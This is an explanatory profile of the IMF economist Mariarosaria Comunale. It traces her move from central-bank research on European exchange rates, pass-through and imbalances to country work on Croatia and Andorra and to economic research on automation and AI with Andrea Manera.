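# Mariarosaria Comunale: from exchange-rate research at central banks to AI policy at the IMF

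## Who is Mariarosaria Comunale, and what career led to the IMF?

Mariarosaria Comunale is an Italian-trained macroeconomist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the economies of its roughly 190 member countries and lends to those that run short of foreign currency. She is a Senior Economist in the European Department, where she works on Croatia and Andorra. Most of her research is on exchange rates, inflation and financial imbalances in Europe.

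People who follow AI policy are more likely to know her from *The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI*, which she and the economist Andrea Manera published in March 2024. The paper surveys what economists had found out about AI and what governments were doing to regulate it. It has 21 citations on *Details about Mariarosaria Comunale*, her page in the online economics index EconPapers. No other working paper from her IMF years has more than two there, though a 2017 journal article on exchange rates and growth has 56.

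AI was a late addition to Comunale's research interests. The Euro Area Business Cycle Network (EABCN) biography *Mariarosaria Comunale*, from her years at the Bank of Lithuania, lists European integration, growth, financial cycles and other macroeconomic subjects, but nothing on technology. By December 2024, she had added artificial intelligence to the research areas in the biography on her website. The IMF still presents her as a macroeconomist. Her current staff profile, *Mariarosaria Comunale*, lists six fields of expertise, including monetary policy and international trade, but not AI.

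### Education and first posts

Comunale earned a bachelor's degree in international economics and currency markets at the University of Trieste in 2004 and a master's in the same subject in 2006. She completed a second master's, in European studies and international relations, at La Sapienza in Rome in 2007, and a doctorate in Money and Finance at Tor Vergata, also in Rome, in 2014.

Comunale worked in public administration early in the seven years between her last master's degree and her doctorate. According to her IMF profile, she was a trainee in the Italian foreign ministry's European integration department in 2007, then a junior research fellow at the Istituto nazionale per il Commercio Estero, the state institute for foreign trade, in 2008 and 2009. In 2010 she went to Brussels as a trainee in the European Commission's budget department.

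Comunale first worked at a central bank during the doctorate, as a research intern at De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, in 2012. Comunale was also a visiting student at Cambridge that year, then spent part of 2013 at Trinity College Dublin and part of 2014 as a trainee at the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt. The Dutch internship seems to have led to a paper by Comunale and J. Hessel, published by the bank in 2014, on why some euro countries had built up large external deficits.

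### Research at a central bank

From 2014 to 2021 Comunale was a Principal Economist in the applied macroeconomic research division of the Bank of Lithuania, in Vilnius. Research economists at a central bank do work similar to a university economist's, but they do it for the bank. They estimate the statistical models that their colleagues use to forecast inflation or judge whether credit is growing too fast, and they answer policymakers' questions. The bank publishes their studies in its own series, and the better ones go on to academic journals, where outside referees check them.

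Comunale's list of *working papers and occasional papers* covers several kinds of research. Some papers examine Lithuania's economy, including its exports of services (2015) and the drivers of investment (2020). The bank also attached the investment study to its September 2020 economic review. Another 2020 paper deals with the country's persistently high suicide rate. The list also includes tools for other researchers, such as a 2015 database that measures the financial cycle, the slow swing of credit and asset prices, in 41 countries. In 2017, she and J. Striaukas surveyed the literature on unconventional monetary policy, so she had already reviewed a large body of research before the 2024 AI review.

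Comunale did much of the work in teams. The ECB and the national central banks run a joint working group on econometric modelling, and Comunale's publications include four of its team reports, on low inflation (2017), the natural rate of interest (2018), financial cycles (2018) and exchange-rate pass-through (2020). Pass-through is the share of an exchange-rate change that shows up in import or consumer prices.

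Comunale arrived in Vilnius just before Lithuania adopted the euro on 1 January 2015. A country may worry more about exchange rates after giving up its currency, because the exchange rate that matters for trade depends on the price of goods as well as the price of the currency. Economists combine the two in the real effective exchange rate, which compares a country's currency with those of its trading partners, weighted by trade and adjusted for differences in prices or costs.

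If Lithuanian costs rise 10 percent more than costs in partner countries, Lithuanian goods become about 10 percent more expensive relative to foreign ones. A country with its own currency could offset this by letting its currency fall by a similar amount. Lithuania cannot do this inside the euro, so it has to adjust through slower wage growth or higher productivity, which can take years and lead to job losses. Lithuania had already pegged its old currency, the litas, to the euro in 2002, so adopting the euro in 2015 changed little in daily trade, but it removed the option of ever changing the peg.

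It is hard to know when there is something to correct. In a country that is catching up with richer neighbours, wages and prices should rise faster than theirs because productivity does. Economists therefore have to estimate the level of wages and prices that such fundamentals would justify and compare it with the actual level. In much of her research from these years, Comunale estimates this gap, called misalignment, for countries across the EU.

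A common interest rate can also lead to imbalances in lending. The ECB sets one rate for the whole euro area, and Lithuania accounts for less than one percent of the area's output. A rate that suits Germany or France may be far too low for a small, fast-growing economy, and cheap credit can then feed a housing boom. After Lithuania's boom of the 2000s, output fell by about 15 percent in 2009. A national central bank in the euro area can still limit lending at home, for instance by capping mortgages relative to the value of the house. M. Rubio and Comunale examined such rules and the effects of the common interest rate in a 2016 paper on Lithuania in the euro area.

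During her Lithuanian period, Comunale also had two longer stays at other central banks. In 2017–2018 she was a visiting researcher at the Oesterreichische Nationalbank, the Austrian central bank, whose foreign research division follows eastern Europe closely. With two economists there, Markus Eller and Mathias Lahnsteiner, she studied whether private borrowing in the region had reached the level that fundamentals would justify, returning to the question of misalignment but for credit instead of exchange rates. In 2018–2019 she worked in the ECB's division for developments outside the euro area, in a type of post reserved for staff of national central banks and international organisations, and co-wrote a study with six others on financial stability in countries hoping to join the EU. She also held a research position at Vilnius University in 2020–2021.

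### From research to a country desk

Comunale joined the IMF between 2021 and the spring of 2023, probably in the earlier part of that span. Her IMF profile lists her job at the Bank of Lithuania as ending in 2021 but gives no start date for her IMF job. Her first IMF working paper came out on 5 May 2023, and such papers take a long time to write. The February 2022 manuscript of *Trade and Structural Change* (Comunale and Felice, 2022) still lists her affiliation as the Bank of Lithuania, but economists often keep the affiliation under which they did the work.

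She started in the Development Macroeconomics division of the Research Department. Economists in that department choose questions that matter to many member countries and have no single government to advise, so Comunale's papers from the period are varied. Two, written with larger teams, are about how central banks in the Caucasus and Central Asia set and explain their policy, and another is about gender and staffing in central banks. The 2024 work on AI and automation also dates from this period, or from the end of it.

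*A Comprehensive MacroEconomic Uncertainty Measure for the Euro Area* (Comunale and Nguyen, 2023) appeared in November 2023 under the names of the Research and Fiscal Affairs Departments. By December 2024, Comunale's own biography listed her as an "Economist" in the European Department, and her title in the current profile is "Senior Economist", so she changed departments within about a year and was promoted some time after. An older version of her IMF staff page, *Mariarosaria Comunale*, still lists her in Research and is out of date.

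A country desk economist, by contrast, follows one or two countries all year, keeps the forecasts and budget figures current, and helps prepare the IMF's regular examination of each country's economy. This examination usually takes place every year and is called the "Article IV consultation", after the article of the IMF's founding treaty that provides for it. A staff team visits the country, collects data and talks to officials, then writes a report for the Executive Board, which represents the member countries. Members have these consultations even when they are economically healthy and don't need a loan. Staff also travel when a country asks to borrow, as the IMF's *Cyprus* (2026) explains.

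Comunale worked on Croatia's 2025 consultation, for example. The IMF's *Republic of Croatia* (2025) names her as one of four economists who held discussions in Zagreb from 22 October to 4 November. They met the finance minister, a deputy governor of the central bank, trade unions and people from private business. The team finished its report on 20 November, and the IMF announced the Board's endorsement on 11 December.

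The team found that the economy was growing fast and starting to overheat. Output had risen by 3.8 percent in 2024. Inflation stood at 4.6 percent in September 2025, among the highest rates in the euro area, and the government deficit was widening from 0.8 percent of GDP in 2023 to about 2.9 percent in 2025. After inflation, public-sector wages rose by about 19 percent on average in 2024, compared with 7½ percent in the private sector.

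Croatia has used the euro since January 2023, so it cannot raise interest rates to cool inflation, and the government's budget is the main instrument left. In *Inflation in Croatia*, Comunale (2025) used a Bayesian vector autoregression to try to measure how much the budget had contributed to inflation. In this model, each variable depends on its own past and on the past of all the others, and the economist adds prior assumptions to steady the estimates when the data series are short. The model then splits movements in inflation into the effects of separate shocks, which are changes that the past does not explain.

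The IMF's *Republic of Croatia: Selected Issues* (2025) estimates that looser fiscal policy in 2024, above all public wage increases, accounted for more than 40 percent of what the model's endogenous shocks contributed to headline inflation, and for about 60 percent of the contribution from shocks that Croatia can influence. These are shares of the shocks' contributions, not of inflation itself, a good part of which comes from abroad in any small country. The estimates also depend on how the model distinguishes a fiscal shock from an ordinary surge in demand, which is never clear-cut. Still, the finding was consistent with the advice of the staff team, which urged the government to restrain public salaries.

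Andorra is a much smaller assignment, with about 89,000 people, and joined the IMF only in October 2020. Comunale was on the team that visited from 24 February to 9 March 2026. The IMF's *Principality of Andorra* (2026) lists meetings with the finance minister, the mayor of the parish of Ordino, and students at the University of Andorra, among others. The country's particular worries are its three banks, which hold assets worth more than five times its annual output, and warmer winters, which threaten the ski season.

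Statistics are also limited. The team was still asking for a full breakdown of GDP by type of spending, which is needed to say much about private investment. Comunale had written a background paper the year before on Andorra's long-run income and what drives it. Like Lithuania and Croatia, Andorra uses the euro and can't set its own interest rate. She has spent most of her working life on small economies in that position.

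### Whose views an IMF paper carries

The papers from these two jobs differ in standing. Two senior officials approved the staff report on Croatia, which then went to the Executive Board. Comunale's inflation study is one of the Selected Issues Papers, which IMF staff write as background for a consultation, and her mission chief authorised its distribution.

A working paper carries less of the IMF's authority. According to the notice printed on Comunale and Nguyen's, the IMF issues working papers as research in progress, "to elicit comments and to encourage debate", and the views in them are the authors' and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Board or its management. Some working papers later appear in refereed academic journals. Comunale and Nguyen's did in 2025, and so did a model of automation and wages that Comunale wrote with four colleagues. EconPapers lists no journal version of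 the AI survey. A newspaper or policy brief that cites that survey as the view of "the IMF" misattributes it, because the views are Comunale and Manera's.

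## What did Comunale's research on exchange rates and European economies find?

Comunale found that EU countries whose goods had become too expensive tended to grow more slowly in the long run, but the result weakens or disappears under several reasonable changes to the method. In her most cited work on inflation, she and Davor Kunovac of the Croatian National Bank found that a weaker euro quickly raises import prices but has very little effect on consumer prices. How much prices change depends on why the euro fell.

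The growth research is about misalignment, the gap between a country's real effective exchange rate and the level that its fundamentals would justify. For example, if a country's index is 110 but its fundamentals justify 100, its goods are 10 percent too expensive, and economists call the rate overvalued.

A country with an overvalued exchange rate tends to export less and import more, which lowers its current account balance. The current account covers trade in goods and services, plus income and transfers across the border. A country with a deficit pays foreigners more than it receives from them and has to borrow or sell assets to cover the difference.

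### Misalignment and growth

*Dutch disease, real effective exchange rate misalignments and their effect on GDP* (Comunale, 2017) examines whether foreign money had made parts of the EU too expensive and whether this had slowed their growth. It uses annual data from 1994 to 2012 for 27 countries, leaving out Luxembourg because it had no usable figures on capital inflows.

"Dutch disease" is the harm that a windfall can do to a country's exporters, named after the decline in Dutch manufacturing that followed large gas discoveries. In Comunale's version, the windfall is foreign capital. If foreign banks lend heavily to a country and the borrowers spend the money on houses and local services, prices and wages in those industries rise because houses and local services can't be imported. Exporters have to match the higher wages but still sell at world prices, so they lose business and shrink.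 Productivity usually grows faster in manufacturing than in construction, so the country may grow more slowly long after the lending has stopped.

To measure misalignment, Comunale estimated how the real exchange rate moves with capital inflows, income per person relative to trading partners, and the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices). She then smoothed these three variables to remove temporary swings and calculated the exchange rate implied by the smoothed values.

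Comunale estimated in the May 2016 working-paper version that Spain went from about 7 percent below its justified level in 2000 to about 9 percent above it in 2008. The 2008 estimates were only 2 percent above for Germany, but about 35 percent above for Lithuania and about 52 percent above for Latvia.

Some of these estimates are hard to believe. Taken literally, the Dutch figure for 2005 means the country's real exchange rate was almost five times its justified level. Comunale treated the Netherlands as an outlier and got much the same growth results without it. She also describes the newer member states as overvalued throughout the period, but her table shows Hungary below its justified level until 2000 and Slovakia until 2002.

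Comunale found that the role of bank lending is less clear than the theory suggests. She expected direct investment, such as a new factory, to make a country more competitive, and bank loans to make it less competitive because they often finance property. But when she entered each type of inflow into her model separately, both were associated with a lower real exchange rate. Bank lending was associated with a higher one only when she entered all the inflows together or let the effect vary with the share of foreign banks in the country. Her explanation is that some of these loans are transfers from a parent bank to its foreign branches.

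Capital inflows are among the fundamentals, so a long lending boom raises the "justified" exchange rate along with the actual one. That makes it hard to say how much of the remaining gap between the two the inflows caused.

Comunale estimated the effect on growth with an error correction model, which separates year-to-year movements from a slower long-run relationship. She found no effect in the short run. In the long run, a 10 percent overvaluation was associated with growth about 1.7 percentage points lower, a large difference for economies that often grow by only 2 percent a year.

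EU countries also share booms and recessions. If a model leaves this out, a common slump may look like an effect of the exchange rate. When Comunale added growth in partner countries and world output, the estimate fell to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. Growth in partner countries had a much clearer effect. An extra percentage point there was associated with almost 0.9 points more growth at home in the long run.

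| Setup in Comunale's working paper | Change in annual growth with a 10 percent overvaluation (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, long run | −1.7 | Yes |
| Adding partner growth and world output, long run | −0.7 | No |
| Model with unobserved common shocks | −0.9 | Yes |
| Alternative estimator using instrumental variables | +0.6 | No |
| Central and eastern members only, common-shocks model | −2.3 | Yes |
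| Same countries, misalignment measured from the current account | +0.8 | Yes, but not after one further control |

The last row fits the argument least well. It uses a measure that defines the justified exchange rate as the one that would bring the current account back to its own justified level. Comunale (2015), in *Current account and REER misalignments in Central Eastern EU countries*, had applied this approach, which the IMF also used, to the countries that joined the EU from 2004 on. With this measure, overvaluation is associated with faster growth, probably because these countries ran large deficits in boom years. The results also depend on the years chosen, since the effect is not significant for 1994–2003 but becomes significant again if the sample runs one year longer.

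Comunale concludes that misalignment was "a further cause" of the decline in GDP, which seems too strong. As she acknowledges, relative income and capital inflows affect both the exchange rate and growth, so it is hard to tell whether misalignment itself lowered GDP. She leaves these variables out of the growth equation, but the misalignment term may then pick up their effect. The evidence better supports a negative association that appears in most setups and is of uncertain size.

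Other economists also disagree about whether the direction of misalignment matters. In 2008, Dani Rodrik found that undervaluation helps growth, using data on 184 countries from 1950 to 2004. The older Washington Consensus view holds that a misaligned rate is harmful in the long run whether it is too high or too low, and a 2016 study of African countries in the franc zone found no benefit from either. Comunale found no robust difference between overvaluation and undervaluation, which leaves her closer to Rodrik. Even if undervaluation works for one country, it can't be a policy for the whole EU, because making one member's goods cheaper makes other members' goods relatively more expensive.

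The companion paper, *Long-run determinants and misalignments of the real effective exchange rate* (Comunale, 2019), started as a chapter of her doctoral thesis. In it she looked more closely at what moves real exchange rates over the same years, mainly to find out whether debt to foreigners pushes the rate down. In theory it should, because a debtor country must eventually run trade surpluses to service the debt, and cheaper goods help it do so.

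Comunale's 2014 version, which covers 28 countries, found this pattern only in the "core" of richer countries close to Germany. In the southern and eastern members, countries with larger accumulated deficits had higher real exchange rates. Rates diverged inside the euro. Italy's, for example, was moderately undervalued until 2002 and then moved above its justified level, while Germany's stayed close to its own until 2009.

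In the 2014 version, Comunale described the influence of the fundamentals as quite similar across groups, but in the journal version's abstract the estimates are "extremely different". The later description fits the 2014 tables better, since the estimate for accumulated current accounts in those tables is positive in the core, slightly negative in the south and strongly negative in the east.

Comunale later studied growth more broadly with Francesco Mongelli of the ECB. In *Who did it?* (Comunale and Mongelli, 2020), they searched for the variables that had consistently supported euro area growth over thirty years, with financial, monetary and institutional factors among the candidates.

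### Exchange-rate pass-through in the euro area

Central banks care about the exchange rate mainly because it affects inflation. Pass-through measures the size of that effect. As a hypothetical example, if the euro falls by 10 percent and consumer prices end up 1 percent higher than they otherwise would have, pass-through to consumer prices is 10 percent.

In *Exchange Rate Pass-Through in the Euro Area*, Comunale and Kunovac (2017) estimated how much exchange-rate changes affect prices in the euro area as a whole and in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Their quarterly data cover at most 1992 to mid-2016. They wrote the paper for an ECB task force on low inflation, when the bank had cut its interest rate to about zero and a weaker euro was one of the few remaining ways to push prices up.

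The effect of the exchange rate on prices is hard to isolate because each influences the other and other factors affect both. Comunale and Kunovac used a Bayesian vector autoregression, the same type of model as in Comunale's 2025 IMF paper on inflation in Croatia, and identified shocks by the pattern each should leave in the data. For instance, they defined an exchange-rate shock as one in which the euro falls, prices in the euro area rise and foreign exporters cut their prices. They therefore assumed the direction of the price response and estimated only its size and timing from the data.

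When such a shock lowers the euro by 1 percent, import prices are 0.8 percent higher after a year, producer prices about 0.6 percent higher and consumer prices less than 0.2 percent higher. The effect shrinks at each stage because the shop price of an imported shirt also covers transport, rent and wages, and because consumers spend much of their money on services that are not imported. Consumer prices also respond more slowly. They complete about 85 percent of their adjustment in the first year and the rest in the second, while import prices adjust almost completely within the first year.

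Exchange-rate pass-through to import prices was higher in Italy and Spain than in Germany and France. Comunale and Kunovac suggest that Italy and Spain buy more goods priced in dollars. Germany imports more from EU members, including some that price their exports in euros.

All these estimates apply to a fall in the euro that isn't caused by changes elsewhere in the economy. But such shocks explained only about 10 percent of the variation in the exchange rate, with a plausible range of 2 to 35 percent. The euro usually moves because of other economic changes, which often affect prices directly.

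If the ECB cuts interest rates by more than investors expected, the euro falls and imports become more expensive. Cheaper credit also pushes prices up by encouraging spending, so measured pass-through is high. If European households start spending more, strong demand raises prices, but it also tends to raise the euro, which makes imports cheaper. Prices and the euro may then rise together, and an economist who looked only at those two series might conclude that a stronger euro causes inflation.

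Comunale and Kunovac therefore identified six kinds of shock: supply and demand in the euro area, supply and demand in the world, the exchange rate, and monetary policy relative to the United States. For each, they measured pass-through by dividing the accumulated change in prices by the accumulated change in the exchange rate. Pass-through was strongest after monetary policy shocks and exchange-rate shocks. Overall pass-through changes over time because the mix of shocks changes. In the last years of their data, they found it was weak for import prices and close to zero for consumer prices.

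This means a forecaster can't apply a past average to the next fall in the euro. That is probably the paper's most useful lesson, and it doesn't depend on any single estimate. The ranking of the shocks is less secure. The model assumed that a monetary loosening weakens the euro, and when Comunale and Kunovac dropped this assumption, pass-through after monetary policy shocks was no longer significant. They report this themselves and urge caution.

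Earlier estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. A project by the German research institute ZEW, *Exchange rate pass-through in the Euro area*, put the effect on consumer prices at 4 percent of the exchange-rate shock after one year and 8 percent after about three. This is a smaller and much slower adjustment than Comunale and Kunovac found. For import prices, Campa and González Mínguez, in *Differences in exchange rate pass-through in the euro area*, found incomplete pass-through in the short run but could not rule out complete pass-through in the long run.

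In a more recent survey, *Exchange Rate Pass-Through in the Euro Area and EU Countries*, Ortega and Osbat (2020) conclude that pass-through in the EU is lower than it was in the 1990s. They warn that a low average doesn't prove the exchange rate is unimportant for inflation, because the average hides large differences between countries, industries and periods.

Comunale returned to the subject in *Shock Dependence of Exchange Rate Pass-Through*, which compares estimates from several studies. The vector autoregressions gave similar results for the immediate effect. Over longer horizons, pass-through was larger in the theoretical models that central banks build from assumptions about how households and firms behave, because monetary policy in those models also responds to the shock. Comunale (2020) also found that monetary policy moved consumer prices more than exchange-rate shocks did, especially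 in the newer member states and the euro-area periphery. The identified shocks explained little of the movement in the exchange rate or consumer prices, which limits how much forecasters can learn from analysing each shock separately.

Comunale also studied exchange rates outside the EU. She and Heli Simola examined how exchange rates and commodity prices affect consumer prices in former Soviet economies. She and Joscha Beckmann studied the financial channel in emerging economies, through which a weaker currency can hurt borrowers by making their dollar debts larger in local currency.

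### How imbalances feed one another

Credit booms, overpriced goods and current-account deficits often appeared together in Europe before 2008, but it is hard to tell which drives which. Comunale (2017) studied them jointly for 27 EU countries over 1994–2012 in *A panel VAR analysis of macro-financial imbalances in the EU*, which the *Journal of International Money and Finance* published in 2022.

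The model tracks how far the current account and the real exchange rate are from their justified levels. It also includes either the financial gap, which measures how far credit and asset prices are from their long-run trend, or the output gap, which does the same for production. Nineteen annual observations per country are too few to estimate how each variable depends on past values of all the others. Comunale therefore pooled the countries in a panel, so that each country's estimates also use data from the others.

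An economist traces a shock by changing one variable in the model and calculating how the others respond over time. If the real exchange rate becomes 5 percent too high this year, the estimated equations give the likely change in the current account next year. That change in turn affects credit and the exchange rate the year after, and so on until the effects die out. The result is a typical path for a group of countries, such as the euro periphery. Some panel models also include links across borders, so that a fall in German demand can affect Austrian exporters.

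Within the euro area, the current account reacted most strongly to misalignment of the real exchange rate. The financial gap could also have a larger effect on it than the output gap. A government that checks only whether the economy is overheating may therefore miss a deficit that comes from lending.

Comunale found that in the euro periphery and in countries outside the euro, a shock to the current account temporarily raised the real exchange rate above its justified level, which made the country less competitive and the swings in its current account larger. In central and eastern Europe, overvaluation could lead to larger deficits in the medium to long run. In the euro core, a higher real exchange rate or a credit expansion might help restore balance, which makes sense for countries such as Germany that had large surpluses to reduce.

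Other economists using similar models have reached compatible results. Morvillier (2018), in *On the impact of the launch of the euro*, compared eleven euro members before and after 1999 and found that their current accounts became significantly more vulnerable to currency misalignment under the euro. Adarov, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Financial and Macroeconomic Imbalances*, studied 24 countries worldwide and also found an important role for the financial cycle.

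The main weakness is that misalignments and gaps are estimates. An error in calculating the justified exchange rate carries over into the later results, and in the growth paper a different definition reversed the sign of the result. The data also end in 2012, just after the crisis. Since then the EU has moved to a persistent current-account surplus of around 3 percent of GDP, according to *The European Union's external imbalances* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Estimates from years of boom and crisis may be a poor guide to how that surplus would respond to a credit boom or a stronger euro today.

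## How did Comunale come to study automation and AI with Andrea Manera?

Comunale probably came to AI through a project that other IMF economists had already started. In January 2024, she and four colleagues published a model of how automation changes the effects of tax cuts and public spending. Ten weeks later, she published the AI review with Andrea Manera, an economist in her division who had studied automation since graduate school. Comunale gives no reason for the new subject in the biography on her website or in her IMF profile, so this explanation is based only on publication dates and the names of her co-authors.

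Comunale's four IMF papers from 2023, on central banks and economic uncertainty, had little to do with technology. Her 2017 survey of unconventional monetary policy, written with Jonas Striaukas, was closer preparation for the 2024 review. It covered both the findings on measures such as large-scale bond purchases and the methods economists use to study them. The 2024 review also organises a fast-growing literature for policymakers, but on a subject much further from her own research.

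### A growth model with robots

Berg, Buffie and Zanna built the original model without Comunale in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018). They treated robots as a separate kind of capital that can replace workers more easily than ordinary machinery can, and assumed that only capitalists and skilled workers save. Comunale and Chris Papageorgiou joined them for *Searching for Wage Growth* (2024), in which they used a variant of the model to study whether familiar economic policies still work in the same way once robots are widespread.

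Comunale was on the team by 2023, since the 2024 paper cites a longer version from that year with her name on it. The project may be older. The authors thank a referee in the January 2024 paper, so a journal had presumably already reviewed a draft, and the number 21-81 in the journal's online record may mean that they submitted it in 2021. Even if they did, Comunale may not have been an author yet.

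"Robot capital" is a broad term here. It includes AI, computers, networks and sensors as well as robots. In the model, firms combine it with low-skilled workers, and combine traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, with high-skilled workers. Output also depends on public infrastructure:

Q = G^η × F[H(S, K), V(L, Z)]

Q is output, G is infrastructure, and η measures how strongly infrastructure raises output. F combines H, the bundle of high-skilled labour (S) and traditional capital (K), with V, the bundle of low-skilled labour (L) and robot capital (Z).

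The results depend mostly on how easily firms can swap one input for another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is 3 between robots and low-skilled workers, a 1 percent rise in low-skilled wages relative to the cost of robots leads firms to use about 3 percent more robots per worker. The authors' best guess is 3, and they also tried values from 1.5 to 5. For high-skilled workers and traditional capital, they prefer values of 1 or less.

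After a corporate tax cut, for example, owners keep more of their profits, so they invest more until the extra return has disappeared. In a traditional model, this gives every worker more equipment and raises all wages by the same percentage. In a model with robot capital, a good part of the new investment goes into machines that do low-skilled work. These machines make high-skilled workers more productive but compete with low-skilled workers, whose wages rise less and can even fall.

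The authors compared cutting the effective corporate tax rate from 27 to 20 percent with spending more on infrastructure or higher education. Each policy initially costs 1.5 percent of GDP. The table shows the long-run effects in percent for the United States, assuming an elasticity of 3 between robots and low-skilled workers in the robot economy and 1 for all other elasticities.

| Policy | Economy | Low-skilled wage | High-skilled wage | GDP |
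|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax cut | Traditional | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Corporate tax cut | With robot capital | +2.1 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Infrastructure, 10 percent return | Traditional | +7.7 | +7.7 | +7.7 |
| Infrastructure, 10 percent return | With robot capital | +6.2 | +8.5 | +8.5 |
| Education, 7 percent return | Traditional | +40.6 | −15.7 | +5.4 |
| Education, 7 percent return | With robot capital | +31.0 | −12.0 | +10.0 |

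If robots replace low-skilled workers even more easily and the other inputs are harder to swap, the tax cut lowers low-skilled wages by 1.2 percent. The gains also arrive slowly. In one simulation of the tax cut, GDP is only 1.75 percent higher after twenty years, and low-skilled wages are 0.2 percent higher.

The education figures look implausibly large because spending on higher education more than doubles, from 1.3 percent of GDP, and the model converts this money into skilled workers at a fixed rate. In the long run, the number of low-skilled workers falls by a quarter, so those who remain can earn much more. Robots also become more valuable, because fewer low-skilled workers compete with them and more skilled workers use them, so the gain in GDP almost doubles once robot capital is included.

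I am wary of the fixed rate. The authors cite evidence that the share of Americans with a college education has changed little since 1980, despite a much larger wage premium for graduates. That evidence concerns wages, not public funding, but it suggests that moving a quarter of low-skilled workers into skilled jobs would be hard.

 

The authors then ranked the policies by overall welfare, which also depends on how much weight a government gives to the future. In the traditional economy, infrastructure and tax cuts both rank above education. With robot capital, education often ranks first. In the version where the other inputs are hard to substitute, education ranks above infrastructure if the government discounts the future by less than about 4.5 percent a year. Private savers discount it by 6 percent, and the British Treasury's 2003 guidance implied rates of roughly 2 to 3.6 percent. When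 the other elasticities are 1, education ranks below infrastructure unless the government also gives extra weight to the incomes of the poor.

Infrastructure does better than the tax cut in every run, but this follows almost directly from the assumptions. Public investment earns at least the same return as private investment, and the government invests every dollar while business owners spend part of their tax cut. The government also pays for all three policies by reducing transfers to capitalists and skilled workers. If it cut transfers to low-skilled workers instead, their consumption would fall immediately.

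Berg, Buffie and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Wage Growth*, reported the same ranking in the *Review of Economic Dynamics*.

### Do the machines replace low-skilled workers?

Berg and colleagues tested their main assumption on American data for 1967–2020. They had no good long-run data on robots or AI, so they used data on information and communication technology instead, such as computers, software and storage devices. They also treated routine jobs as low-skilled labour and non-routine jobs as high-skilled labour, which puts carpenters and repairers in the low-skilled group and cooks and waiters in the high-skilled one.

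They estimated an elasticity of 2.5 between this technology and routine workers, and found that it had risen since the 1990s. The narrow range around the estimate, from 2.46 to 2.63, probably understates the uncertainty. Two series that both rise for decades can look closely related even when neither affects the other. Economists check for this with a cointegration test, and the data behind this estimate failed it.

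The evidence that skilled workers are safer is weaker still. In the authors' preferred model, the elasticity between the technology and non-routine workers is only 0.5. In two alternative models that group the inputs differently, it is 1.9 and 2.1, not far below the figures for routine workers. The authors rejected both alternatives because each implied a negative elasticity elsewhere, which makes no economic sense. That is a fair reason, but the low figure for skilled workers depends on this choice of model.

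In *The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI*, Comunale and Manera (2024) cite the robot model as evidence that machines have become better substitutes for low-skilled workers, but explain that AI looks different because most studies find highly educated office workers to be the most exposed. Exposed workers are not necessarily replaced. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF working paper, compares local labour markets in the United States and finds that employment and wages fell more where firms adopted more AI. The effects were spread across workers much as in earlier waves of automation that replaced routine work.

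If AI does replace skilled workers, the case for education could weaken considerably. In the model, education helps by moving people out of jobs where they compete with machines and into jobs where machines make them more productive. AI might move some graduates in the opposite direction. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they assume education will keep producing skills that complement technology, and at the historical rate, and that large language models "may look somewhat different" from the technology they modelled.

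### Manera and the task framework

Andrea Manera came to the subject from labour economics and the study of innovation. Manera completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2022, advised by Daron Acemoglu, Martin Beraja and John Van Reenen, and joined the IMF's Development Macroeconomics division that September. Acemoglu helped develop the task framework used in much of the research on automation.

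In this framework, production consists of tasks, and firms assign each task to workers or machines. Suppose an accounting firm employs eight clerks, each doing one task. Software takes over two of the tasks, so the firm needs only six clerks for the same amount of work. If the software also lets the firm lower its prices, and this brings in 20 percent more business, the firm needs about seven clerks. It would need a third more business to keep all eight.

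The effect on workers therefore depends on how many tasks they lose, how much automation raises productivity, and how easily they can move to other work. According to Comunale and Manera, the framework explains half the decline in labour's share of income across American industries between 1987 and 2016.

The robot model uses an overall elasticity to describe how easily robots can replace low-skilled workers, without modeling individual tasks. Berg and colleagues argue that the two approaches should give similar answers to their questions, because a high elasticity is another way of describing tasks that machines can easily take over. But the task framework is better suited to AI that can do only some parts of a lawyer's job.

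Manera's best-known work on automation is probably *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), written with Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They argue that the United States taxes labour too heavily relative to capital, leading firms to automate too much. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100, including $25 in tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $90, including $5 in tax. The firm saves $10 by buying the machine. Without the taxes, the worker would cost $75 and the machine $85, so automating the job wastes $10 of resources.

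Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible one would raise employment by about 4 percent and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.1 to 2 percent, and adding a tax on automation to them would help. They reasoned that the last tasks firms choose to automate bring little gain in productivity, but workers still lose their jobs.

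Other economists dispute how often automation destroys jobs. Philippe Aghion and three co-authors found that employment rose with automation in French manufacturing. If that holds more widely, a tax on automation could reduce employment. But studies of individual firms can't show whether automation raises employment overall, because a firm that automates may grow by taking customers from competitors, which then lay off workers.

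In the robot model, the number of workers of each type doesn't respond to wages, so a tax cut can change pay but can't cause unemployment. The tax paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo complements the model by estimating the effects on employment. Both teams conclude that lower taxes on capital can encourage investment that does little for the workers it competes with.

Manera and Michele Fornino also studied why firms keep any workers when robots are cheaper. They modelled firms that face unpredictable demand and can hire and fire people faster than they can buy and sell machines. Such firms still employ people, but for short bursts of work, so jobs become less stable. Strict rules on hiring and firing remove the advantage of workers' flexibility, so automation threatens employment more. Manera and Martina Uccioli studied labour-market reforms in Europe between 2000 and 2016. Where governments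 substantially loosened protection for temporary workers, the share of innovating firms that developed new products rose by 10 percentage points, while the share that specialised in new production processes fell by the same amount.

### How the review came together

Comunale knew of Manera's research by January 2024. Berg and colleagues cite the tax paper as an important exception in a literature that had rarely examined how automation changes the effects of policy. By then, Comunale and Manera also worked in the same division, and other IMF economists were writing about AI. VoxDev's profile of one of them, *Carlo Pizzinelli*, lists a staff discussion note and two working papers on the subject.

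Papageorgiou connects the two projects. He co-wrote the robot model and, with Andrew Berg, authorised its release as a working paper. He then authorised the AI review, in which Comunale and Manera thank him for comments. This makes it plausible that the review grew out of the earlier project, but they don't describe how they started or who wrote which part.

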